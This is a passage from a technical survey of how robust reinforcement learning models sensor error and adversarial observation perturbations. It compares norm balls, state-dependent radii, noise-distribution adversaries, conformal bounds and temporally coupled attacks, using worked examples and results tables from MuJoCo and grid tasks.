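A radius in original units is easier to compare with a sensor's data sheet, but a single radius applies the same number to quantities with different units. A radius of 0.1 allows an error of 10 cm in a position measured in metres and of almost 6 degrees in an angle measured in radians. A robot with a good compass and poor positioning would need a larger radius for position than for angle.

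### Errors in one coordinate at a time

Chen and colleagues show that an error can affect a policy more in some coordinates than in others. They added a constant error to one of the 11 inputs at a time of a PPO policy for the hopper, and averaged the total reward over 20 episodes. Without an error, the policy earned 3,548. The table gives its reward with the error in each of six inputs.

| Input with the error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
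|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Forward speed | 3,491 | 3,246 | 3,218 | 2,399 |
| Vertical speed | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |
| Foot angular velocity | 3,580 | 2,966 | 2,524 | 1,744 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso angle had no harmful effect, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduced the policy's reward by 88%. These two errors count as equally large in an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of 0.4.

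Which inputs the policy is most sensitive to also depends on the size of the error. Up to 0.3, it was most sensitive to height, out of 11 inputs. Angular velocity hardly mattered at 0.2 but became the most sensitive input at 0.4. Anyone who measured sensitivity only for very small errors would not have expected this collapse.

The experiment covers one policy and errors in one direction. The paper does not specify whether the errors are in physical units or standard deviations. If the torso angle was in radians, an error twice as large as the tilt that ends an episode did not affect the policy. If the errors were in standard deviations, the differences between inputs partly reflect how much each input varied.

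### A set sized by the return it costs

Separate radii already had a precedent outside reinforcement learning. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-Uniform Perturbations*, introduced sets of this kind for classification and prediction, and Wong and Kolter had proposed learning a perturbation set with a neural network in 2020. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to a trained policy's observations and let the radii change from state to state:

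$$B_r(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le r_i(s)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

They expect a robot that is about to fall to be more sensitive than a stable one, so it should have smaller radii. Their aim is to find the largest set that lowers the policy's return by no more than a chosen tolerance β:

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Bigl[\sum_i r_i(s)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\nu}\,\bigl[J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\bigr]\le\beta$$

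Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits without an attack, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. $J(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted return, and $J(\pi_\nu)$ is its return under an adversary $\nu$ whose perturbations stay inside the set.

An exact solution would require finding the worst adversary for every candidate set and the states the robot reaches under attack. Chen and colleagues use the states from ordinary runs instead. This is reasonable only if the attack does not take the robot far from its usual path, so they add a penalty, with weight α, for the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions with and without the attack.

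Around each state, they approximate the effect of a perturbation δ on this penalised loss by a slope and a curvature:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(s)\,\delta-g(s)^\top\delta$$

The slope g is the rate at which the expected quality of the action changes as the observation starts to move away from the true state. The matrix H describes how that rate changes, and it includes the penalty. Because H couples the coordinates, the problem has no simple solution in this form.

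They therefore replace H with a diagonal matrix M that gives at least as large a loss for every perturbation. Each diagonal entry Mᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in one column of H, plus a small constant. The replacement can make the set smaller than necessary, but it allows the program to calculate each coordinate's contribution separately. The constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Bigl[\sum_i\bigl(\tfrac12M_i(s)\,r_i(s)^2+|g_i(s)|\,r_i(s)\bigr)\Bigr]\le(1-\gamma)\beta$$

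where the factor 1 − γ converts a loss over the whole run into an average loss per step. The best radii then have a closed form:

$$r_i^*(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\gamma)\beta+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_i g_i^2/M_i\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_i 1/M_i\bigr]}}$$

A coordinate with a large slope or curvature gets a small radius. The number κ is the same for all states and coordinates and makes the predicted loss equal to the tolerance.

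For example, suppose an observation has two coordinates whose slopes are zero and whose curvatures are 1 and 4 in every state. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of β = 20, the allowed loss per step is 0.2. The formula gives κ = √(0.4/1.25), or about 0.57, so the radii are 0.57 and 0.14. The second radius is a quarter of the first because its coordinate has four times the curvature. Raising the tolerance to 80 would double both radii.

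To test a policy, the program first estimates κ from ordinary runs, then calculates a new set at each step and lets an attack choose an observation from it. The closed form is valid only if every radius is positive and below a fixed maximum. In the experiments, the program clips the radii to the range [0.001, 2.5].

### Whether the tolerance held

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, using policies from four training methods and tolerances of 5, 10, 20 and 40, for a total of 48 settings. In each setting, they tried random noise, the critic attack, the MAD attack and PA-AD, and recorded the largest loss. This loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 settings (77%) and exceeded it by more than a quarter in seven. The three largest losses were between 106 and 128, all with a tolerance of 40.

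The HalfCheetah results show how these sets differ from a ball. All values are discounted returns.

| Training | Return without attack | Largest loss, ball with ε = 0.10 | Largest loss, new set with β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 17.2 |
| SA penalty | 349.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| ATLA | 345.7 | 102.0 | 13.4 |
| WocaR | 331.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 |

With the ball, the same radius caused almost no loss for one policy and a very large loss for another. The new sets kept all four losses below 20. That makes β easier to interpret than ε, but the large differences under the ball were useful because they showed which policies were robust. When the sets limit every policy to a similar loss, researchers have to compare the sizes of the sets to see this. On Hopper, policies trained with the SA penalty had larger radii than the others in nearly every coordinate.

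The 77% is probably optimistic, because a stronger search could only increase the largest loss in each setting. The tests did not include robust Sarsa, which was often the most damaging attack in the evaluation by Andam and colleagues.

The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight α. Chen and colleagues chose it separately for each robot and training method, with values from 0.0075 to 0.25. For WocaR policies on Hopper with a tolerance of 40, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.15 raised the loss from 22 to 189. They prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed β:

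$$\frac{\gamma^2\,\bigl(\max_{s,a}|A^\pi(s,a)|\bigr)^2}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average action in state $s$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, the limit is about 3.3 million even if no advantage is larger than 1. The ordinary hopper's discounted return is about 269, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee.

A policy can also fail seriously even when its discounted loss is small. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value, so a fall late in an episode has little effect on the discounted return. PA-AD lowered the discounted return of the SA-trained hopper by 30, or 12%, which was within the tolerance of 40, but the total reward dropped from 3,203 to 1,198, a loss of 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the average return instead.

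### Errors a policy can bear and errors a sensor makes

The method sizes the set from the policy's performance and uses no information about the sensor. The corridor robot turns once its reading reaches 2.5 m, so a set sized by lost return would be wide at 1 m and very narrow at 2.4 m. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m at any distance, the narrow set leaves out the errors that would crash the robot, so the robot could do well in every test inside the set and still crash in the building.

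The radii are more useful as a requirement for the sensor. If the method gives a radius of 4 mm for the torso height in some state and the sensor is accurate only to 10 mm, an engineer should look for a better sensor or a less sensitive policy. A radius larger than the sensor's error does not prove that the policy is safe, because the calculation involves many approximations.

Chen and colleagues use the sets only to test finished policies. Using them in training could be counterproductive, because the sets shrink wherever the policy is weak and would give it the least practice there. Chen and colleagues also point out that estimates from early runs may be unreliable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also weakens attacks in some states, but it bases their strength on how much reward an agent that had adapted to the attack could still get. Attacks can therefore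 still be strong in states where the current policy is weak but a better one could cope.

### Errors that occur together

A box with a separate radius for each coordinate allows every combination of errors within its limits, but real errors are often correlated across coordinates. For example, if a robot calculates both its position and its speed from the same wheel sensor, a wheel that is slightly smaller than the software assumes makes both readings too high. Chen and colleagues leave such correlations to later work.

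An ellipse can represent such a relationship. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors, which records how much each one varies and how strongly they vary together. The set is then

$$\{\hat s:\ (\hat s-s)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat s-s)\le c^2\}$$

where c sets the overall size. Suppose the errors in a robot's x and y coordinates each have a standard deviation of 5 cm and a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are 10 cm too high, the square root of the left-hand side is about 2.1. If one is 10 cm too high and the other 10 cm too low, it is about 8.9. An ellipse with c = 3 contains the first error and excludes the second, but any box centred on the true position that contains one must contain the other. To draw the ellipse, an engineer has to measure Σ by comparing readings with known positions, because the policy's returns do not reveal how the sensor's errors are related.

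## How well a ball describes random sensor error

Researchers use norm balls to model ordinary sensor error as well as attacks. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues motivated their work with "unavoidable sensor errors or equipment inaccuracy". They gave the example of a car misled by its GPS and named bounded measurement error as a possible perturbation set. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues added that noisy observations are one reason policies that work in simulation can fail on real machines.

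This argument claims that the sensor's error never exceeds a known bound and that a policy should prepare for the worst error within that bound. A sensor's error can stay within the bound without justifying that much caution. Suppose the corridor robot's position error is equally likely to take any value up to 0.6 m in either direction. At 2 m, there is a 1/12 probability that the reading exceeds the 2.5 m threshold and the robot turns into the wall. At 3 m, there is the same probability that the reading falls below the threshold and the robot drives down the stairs. The robot's average return from the start is 5.4, compared with 8.1 with perfect readings and −9 under the worst adversary with the same bound.

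### Unknown but bounded errors

A bound is easiest to justify when engineers know little else about an instrument. A data sheet may state a tolerance, the largest error the manufacturer allows under specified conditions. To learn how often smaller errors of each size occur, engineers have to compare many readings with known values, and those frequencies can change with temperature or wear. A bound also covers errors that follow any pattern. If no reading is wrong by more than 10 cm, the set contains the errors whether they are random, constant or affect two axes together.

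Control engineers have worked with such errors since the 1960s. In *Recursive state estimation*, Schweppe (1968) assumed only that measurement errors and disturbances have known limits on their size or total energy. The estimate is then a set of possible states instead of a single best guess.

In the corridor, suppose no reading is wrong by more than 0.4 m. A first reading of 2.0 m puts the robot between 1.6 m and 2.4 m. After it drives forward one metre, it must be between 2.6 m and 3.4 m. A second reading of 2.8 m, taken alone, allows any position from 2.4 m to 3.2 m, and some of those are short of the doorway. Only positions from 2.6 m to 3.2 m fit both readings, and all of them are in the doorway, so the robot can safely turn.

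With several coordinates, the exact set is usually impractical to compute. Schweppe's algorithm instead tracks an ellipsoid that always contains the true state. The motivating problem was tracking an evasive target, so this early worst-case model was meant for a setting with an opponent.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credit Witsenhausen with first taking this approach, studied two kinds of limit. One applies to the measurement error v at every instant:

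$$v^\top R^{-1}v\le 1$$

The matrix R describes the instrument's errors. If R is ε² times the identity matrix, the set is an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Other choices of R give each axis its own limit or tilt the ellipsoid to represent correlated errors. Bertsekas and Rhodes considered this type of limit the more important one in practice, but the states it allows have no simple description, so they computed an ellipsoid that contains them.

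The other limit applies to the total error and disturbance over a run, much like the whole-episode budgets in some certificates. Under this limit, the set of possible states of a linear system is exactly an ellipsoid. Its centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. Assuming bounded errors can therefore give the same best estimate as assuming random errors, and only the guarantees about that estimate differ.

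This tradition supports using a bound when the distribution is unknown. It gives no reason to use the same ε on every axis, or to treat each reading in isolation as most policies trained on a ball do.

### Gaussian noise in eleven coordinates

Many engineers model sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, which puts no limit on the size of an error. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that complete robustness to such noise would require an infinite radius. They suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which covers 95% of readings of a single coordinate. Their collision-avoidance task had two uncertain coordinates, and if the errors are independent, both fall within that radius on only 91% of steps.

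The hopper has 11 coordinates. Suppose each has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Here σ measures the sensor's noise, not how much the coordinate itself varies as the hopper moves. The chance that all 11 errors stay within r standard deviations at one step is

$$\bigl[2\Phi(r)-1\bigr]^{11}$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For r = 3, each error stays inside with probability 0.9973, and 0.9973¹¹ is 0.971. The observation therefore leaves the box on 2.9% of steps, or about 29 times in an episode of 1,000.

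An episode contains 11,000 separate errors. To keep all of them inside with 95% probability, the radius must satisfy

$$\bigl[2\Phi(r)-1\bigr]^{11{,}000}=0.95$$

Each error must then stay inside with probability 0.9999953, which requires r = 4.58.

| Radius of the box | Steps with every error inside | Expected steps outside, per 1,000 | Chance that a whole episode stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
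| 2σ | 59.9% | 401 | practically zero |
| 3σ | 97.1% | 29 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| 4σ | 99.93% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 4.58σ | 99.995% | 0.05 | 95% |

The Humanoid's observation has 348 coordinates, so a 3σ box contains every error on only 39% of steps. But the radius needed to contain every error in an episode grows slowly with the episode's length, reaching about 5.3σ for 1,000 steps.

The usual hopper radius of 0.075 would therefore contain every sensor error in an episode with 95% probability if the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.016 in normalised units (0.075/4.58). If the torso height varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, this corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 1.6 mm.

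If the sensor error falls outside the box at some time step, no certificate for the box covers that step, but the hopper will not necessarily fall. The error may even be less harmful than many errors inside the box, because usually only one coordinate has exceeded its limit.

The box also contains combinations of errors that random noise almost never produces. An attack can push all 11 coordinates in their most harmful directions at once. The chance that independent noise pushes them all in those directions, each by at least 1σ, is 0.159¹¹, or about 1 in 600 million. At 125 decisions per second, one hopper would encounter such an error about every 58 days, and a fleet of 1,000 about every 80 minutes, so rare combinations of small errors can matter for a large fleet. If each error must be at least 3σ, the chance falls to about 3 in 10³², too low for any fleet to encounter one, and the corners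 of the 4.58σ box are even further out.

An ℓ2 ball fits this noise better, because independent Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation form a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. A ball of radius 6.25σ contains every error vector in an episode with the same 95% probability as the box, and has about 1/35 of its volume.

Experiments by Everett and colleagues also show how much milder random errors are than adversarial ones. In CartPole, uniform noise of up to 0.5 lowered an ordinary policy's average return from 200 to 145, a smaller loss than the adversarial attack limited to 0.075 caused. Under uniform noise, their defence, CARRL, earned the most reward when its assumed radius was smaller than the noise's true bound, both in CartPole and in collision avoidance. Preparing for every error within the bound can therefore make the policy too cautious, even when engineers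 know the bound exactly.

### Errors that fit a ball badly

Independent Gaussian noise suits a ball because its errors are centred on the true value and have the same spread everywhere. Many instruments' errors lack these properties.

A norm ball does not distinguish constant bias from random noise, although the two need different remedies. Averaging 100 independent readings of a stationary object reduces the noise's standard deviation from 5 cm to 0.5 cm, but leaves a 5 cm bias, such as one from a badly mounted sensor, unchanged. Calibration removes the bias but not the noise.

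Other errors grow with distance. A stereo camera measures depth from the disparity d, the horizontal shift of an object between its two images. If f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the lenses, the depth is z = fb/d. A small disparity error Δd then changes the depth by about

$$\Delta z\approx\frac{z^2}{fb}\,\Delta d$$

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 10 cm apart, and the disparity is wrong by a quarter of a pixel. The depth error is 1.4 cm at 2 m and 36 cm at 10 m. A fixed radius of 36 cm covers both errors, but it makes the robot treat the depth of an obstacle 2 m away as 25 times more uncertain than it is.

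Errors on different axes can also come from the same source. Suppose a rotating range finder measures an object 20 m away, with a distance error of 2 cm and an angle error of one degree. The angle error shifts the measured position about 35 cm sideways. The possible positions form a narrow strip, and if the object is diagonally ahead of the robot, the errors in x and y are strongly correlated. A round ball that contains the strip also allows distance errors of 35 cm. A tilted ellipsoid would fit the strip well, but its tilt would have to change with the object's direction.

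Dropouts, when the sensor briefly returns no measurement, produce very large errors if the software records the missing value as zero. The hopper's episode ends when its torso drops to 0.7 m, so a height reading of zero is always wrong by more than that. If the height varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the error is at least 7 standard deviations, over 90 times the usual radius. But a program can easily recognise a height of zero as impossible and ignore it, whereas a reading that is wrong by a few millimetres can look valid. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its danger here.

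Finally, a sensor may be accurate nearly all the time but occasionally be far off. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. Between tall buildings, a signal may reach the receiver only after bouncing off a wall, and the longer path makes the satellite seem farther away. Suppose the position error along one axis normally has a standard deviation of 1 m, but one reading in 1,000 is wrong by 50 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.87 m, so a radius of two standard deviations is 3.7 m, which excludes the 50 m errors. A radius of 50 m includes them but allows a 50 m error at every step, which makes the GPS nearly useless to the policy. A model of this sensor must include how often the large errors occur.

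### An adversary limited by a noise distribution

If engineers know the noise distribution, they can use it in place of a hard boundary. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, let the adversary choose a whole distribution ν of observations and penalise it for departing from the known noise p:

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]+\tau\,D_f(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

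The f-divergence D_f measures how far ν is from p, and the weight τ sets how much a departure costs. When D_f is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}[Q(s,a)]/\tau\bigr)$$

The adversary starts with the natural frequency of each reading and makes harmful readings more common.

Suppose the corridor robot is at 2 m and noise makes it turn by mistake 5% of the time. The action value is 9 for driving and −10 for turning. The table shows how τ changes the chance of a harmful reading. The last column gives the value used in training, $-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p[\exp(-Q/\tau)]$, which includes the penalty.

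| Weight τ | Chance of a harmful reading | Value at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5% | 8.05 |
| 20 | 12% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Close to zero | Almost 100% | Almost −10 |

A very large weight gives ordinary random noise, and a weight near zero gives the worst case. The norm ball is a special case in which p is uniform inside the ball and zero outside.

Nakanishi and colleagues approximate this adversary by drawing 64 observations from p and choosing among them with these weights, so the adversary can choose only errors that the noise model produced. They built the method on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, so the adversary needs no extra runs in the environment.

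The experiments used Gaussian noise on four MuJoCo robots, with τ = 4 in training. Ordinary SAC policies lost much of their return as the attack grew stronger. Against attacks with τ between 4 and 2,048, the new policies matched or outperformed policies trained with the state-adversarial penalty. On Hopper, the penalised policies did better against attacks with τ of 1 or less, which are stronger than the one the new policies had trained on. On HalfCheetah, training on nearly plain Gaussian noise gave a higher return without an attack but less protection against strong attacks, so choosing the weight involves a trade-off.

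A second version draws a random point from the ball on some steps and, on the rest, uses gradient search to look for the worst point. The share of worst-case steps rose gradually during training from zero to 80% or 100%. Under conventional ℓ∞ attacks, it generally matched or beat the penalty on HalfCheetah and Ant, and did slightly worse on Walker2d.

Both versions depend on the assumed noise distribution p, so if p leaves out GPS reflections, the policy will not train on them. The group's 2025 follow-up, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, kept the penalty but chose a uniform p on the ℓ∞ ball, in line with most related research.

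### Putting return before robustness

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, address the case where nobody knows the noise distribution. They write T(ŝ|s) for the unknown probability of observing ŝ in state s. Noise turns a policy π into an average over the readings it might receive:

$$\pi_T(a\mid s)=\sum_{\hat s}T(\hat s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\hat s)$$

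The loss from noise is J(π) − J(π_T), the difference between the two policies' returns. A worst-case adversary is the special case in which T assigns probability 1 to a single false observation.

The method is lexicographic, meaning that it ranks its goals in a fixed order. It first finds the highest return a policy can achieve without noise. Then, among policies that achieve nearly that much, it looks for the one whose action probabilities change least when noise affects the readings. This limits how much noise-free return can be lost, whereas a state-adversarial penalty sets no such limit.

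Because the real noise T is unknown, training uses artificial noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues choose noise that changes the behaviour of every policy except those that ignore their observations. Uniform and Gaussian noise both meet this condition. A policy that ignores its observations is immune to all observation noise, so moving towards such policies should also help against T. The required return keeps training from moving so far in that direction that the policy becomes useless.

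The theory guarantees that the return without noise stays within the tolerance of an optimum, possibly a local one, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of robustness to the real noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that training with different artificial noise can produce very different policies.

The experiments used small grid tasks in which an agent has to avoid lava or moving obstacles, and the target was to keep 99% of the ordinary return. The table compares ordinary PPO, the tested method with uniform training noise, and PPO with the state-adversarial penalty. Each score comes from the median of ten trained agents.

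| Task and test noise | Ordinary PPO | Lexicographic PPO | State-adversarial PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap, uniform | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap, Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LavaGap, adversarial | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing, none | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing, Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
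| LavaCrossing, adversarial | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles, none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles, uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles, Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DynamicObstacles, adversarial | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In all three tasks, the lexicographic policy did better under random noise and the state-adversarial policy did better under an adversary, although the difference under an adversary is small compared with the variation in scores. The uniform test noise matched the training noise, which favours the lexicographic policy. But a lexicographic policy trained on Gaussian noise also beat the state-adversarial policy under uniform noise in all three tasks.

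These results are evidence against using worst-case training as a general remedy for sensor noise. They also show that training for random noise cannot replace worst-case training when there is a real attacker. With A2C, another training algorithm, the lexicographic policies scored near or below zero under the adversary in two of the three tasks.

### Sets with a stated coverage probability

Engineers can also choose a set from measured errors without assuming a distribution. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use it for controllers that act on an estimated state:

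1. Engineers record M calibration runs in which they also know the true state.
2. For each run, they note the largest error at any sampling time.
3. They sort these M numbers from smallest to largest.
4. For 95% coverage, they take the number in position 0.95(M + 1), rounded up, as the radius.

With 99 runs, the radius is the 95th smallest of the runs' largest errors. A new run from the same process is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its largest error stays within the radius with at least 95% probability. The method treats each run as a single sample, so errors within a run may depend on one another and on the state.

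The result is still a ball, but the designer now chooses its radius so that the error leaves it in at most 5% of runs. If the hopper had independent Gaussian noise, many calibration runs would give an ℓ∞ radius close to 4.58σ, even if the designer didn't know the noise was Gaussian. Jahanshahi and Chen widen the radius between sampling times because the error can grow, then in effect enlarge each obstacle by that amount. The controller still plans for the worst error inside the ball.

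The guarantee requires calibration runs that resemble later ones. A new policy that visits different places, or an attacker who begins to alter readings, can make the old radius too small. The 95% is also an average over all runs. For example, the 80% of runs that take a well-lit route could stay inside the ball 99% of the time, while the 20% that take a dark route stay inside only 79% of the time.

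It also matters whether the probability applies to one observation or to a whole run. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses each observation to construct a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The set need not be a ball. A program called a shield uses it to restrict the agent's actions, and the case study is an aircraft that steers along taxiways. If each set has 95% coverage and failures are independent, the chance that every set contains the true state over a run of 50 observations is only 7.7%.

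When errors are large in only a few places, a single radius for the whole run can be larger than needed everywhere else. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions, each with its own radius. One way to keep 95% coverage for a whole run is to split the permitted 5% miss rate equally, which allows about 0.7% for each of seven regions.

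One of their tests used a simulated car that has to climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. They used the radii to compute ranges covering all the positions the car could reach in 90 steps. With seven regions, the total width of these ranges was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varied the radius by time instead of position. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the seven-region bounds 95.2% of the time.

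The advantage depended on using enough regions. With two regions, the total width was at least 9.5, far worse than with the time-based method. Every version with four or more regions did better than that method, but with more regions the program had to check more cases. Verification took 256 hours with seven regions and about 48 hours with the time-based method. In a second simulation, of a small racing car with a laser scanner, most of the error occurred near a corner of the track, so a radius large enough for the corner would be larger than necessary on the straight.

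## Errors that are linked over time

A norm ball limits the error in each reading separately. With a radius of 20 cm, a position error can be +20 cm at one step and −20 cm at the next. Sensor faults seldom behave this way. A badly mounted sensor gives the same error at every step, a warming instrument drifts slowly, and a slow data link delivers the robot's position from a moment ago. To describe such faults, researchers have to limit the whole sequence of errors as well as each error. Some certificates do this only partly, with a whole-episode budget that caps the total size of the errors but allows them in any order.

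### Bias, alternation and delay

Suppose a robot has to stop on a mark 40 cm ahead. At each step it reads its position and moves half the measured distance to the mark. The table gives its true position in centimetres with exact readings and with three faults: a constant error of +20 cm, an error that alternates between +20 and −20 cm, and readings that arrive one step late. The late readings are also wrong by at most 20 cm.

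| Step | Exact | Constant bias | Alternating error | One-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 50 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 19.4 | 31.9 | 45 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 19.7 | 45.9 | 40 |
| Eventually | 40 | 20 | 33.3 and 46.7 in turn | 40 |

The bias makes the robot stop 20 cm short. The alternating error leaves it swinging about 7 cm on either side of the mark, and the delay makes it overshoot by 10 cm before it settles.

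The damage also depends on how strongly the robot reacts to its readings. If it moves only a tenth of the measured distance at each step, the alternating error moves it about 1 cm either side of the mark, but the bias still leaves it 20 cm short. A smoothness penalty encourages such small corrections, so in this task it would protect against the alternating error but not the bias. If the robot moves the whole measured distance in each step, the delay keeps it swinging between 0 and 80 cm forever.

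A late position reading is wrong by the distance the robot has moved since the sensor took it. For a given delay, the error is proportional to speed, so no fixed radius describes it well. A delay of 0.1 seconds causes an error of 5 cm at 0.5 m/s, 50 cm at 5 m/s and none at rest. A perturbation set B(s) can describe the delay exactly only if the state s includes the previous position, or something equivalent.

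### Limiting the change between steps

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit to the ball. They compare errors to wind, which does not blow hard from the north-west at one moment and from the south-east at the next. If δₜ is the error at step t, a temporally coupled adversary must satisfy

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

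The new limit allows a constant bias or a slow drift but rules out sudden reversals. It has no effect once $\bar\varepsilon$ reaches 2ε, the largest possible change between two errors in the ball. The adversary must remember its last error, whereas the standard SA-MDP adversary reacts only to the current state.

In most of the experiments $\bar\varepsilon$ was ε/5, so an error could reverse completely in ten steps. Ten steps take 0.08 seconds for the simulated hopper, so the error could still change far faster than a warming sensor drifts.

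Their training method, GRAD, treats the policy and the adversary as players in a game and keeps a growing collection of each:

1. The program plays every policy against every adversary and records the average returns.
2. It calculates a mix of policies and a mix of adversaries such that neither side could gain by changing its own mix. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game so far.
3. It trains a new policy against adversaries drawn from their mix, and a new adversary against policies drawn from theirs.
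4. It adds both to the collections and repeats.

ATLA trains a policy against only the latest adversary, while GRAD also trains it against earlier ones. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in fixed-length tasks with a finite set of actions. The MuJoCo robots in their tests have continuous actions, so the proof does not cover them.

Under a coupled version of the PA-AD attack, GRAD's average return on five robots was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. In a further test, the limit applied to the average error over the last ten steps:

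| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with PA-AD | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's advantage over the better alternative ranged from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. Some of this advantage may come from longer training, since GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the ATLA policies for 2 or 10 million. Training GRAD took about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the simpler robots and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

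### A growing limit for tasks with safety costs

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study robots that have to keep a safety cost low while they earn reward. The cost rises when a robot enters a hazardous area or breaks a speed limit, for example. One of their motivating cases is an attacker who shines a slowly brightening beam at a car's camera until the car mistakes the glare for a lane marking. Their limit on the change between steps therefore grows with the size of the previous error:

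$$\bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|\delta_{t-1}\|$$

This limit never shrinks, so the coupling eventually disappears. If the limit starts at ε/5, α is 0.1, and every error has the full size ε, it reaches 2ε after 18 steps. From then on, the adversary can choose any error in the ordinary ball.

TCRL trains a network to estimate the worst-case future cost and keeps the estimate below a threshold. The network works like WocaR's worst-case critic, so its estimate covers every error in the ordinary ball and does not account for the coupling. Two further constraints keep successive rewards weakly correlated and prevent abrupt changes in their distribution, which should make it harder for an attacker to learn from past rewards.

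The tests used a simulated ball and car that either circled a hazard or ran between two boundaries. Each entry lists the reward, then the safety cost.

| Task | Ordinary training, coupled attack | Training against a cost-raising attack, coupled attack | TCRL, coupled attack | TCRL, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 631 / 75.4 | 522 / 25.3 | 709 / 3.8 | 669 / 0 |
| Ball-Run | 1,058 / 241.5 | 962 / 29.3 | 1,155 / 1.6 | 1,032 / 0 |
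| Car-Circle | 151 / 2.7 | 116 / 2.8 | 177 / 2.4 | 161 / 0 |
| Car-Run | 684 / 30.8 | 598 / 0.4 | 900 / 0.2 | 760 / 0 |

TCRL had the lowest cost and the highest reward under the coupled attack in every task. But the attack was meant to lower a single quantity, the reward minus a fraction of the cost, and against TCRL it raised that quantity above its unattacked level in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rewards to TCRL's cautious strategy, but a stronger search might have found a more damaging attack. An uncoupled attack that aimed only to raise the cost raised it more, to 15.6 in Ball-Circle.

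### Whether coupling weakens the adversary

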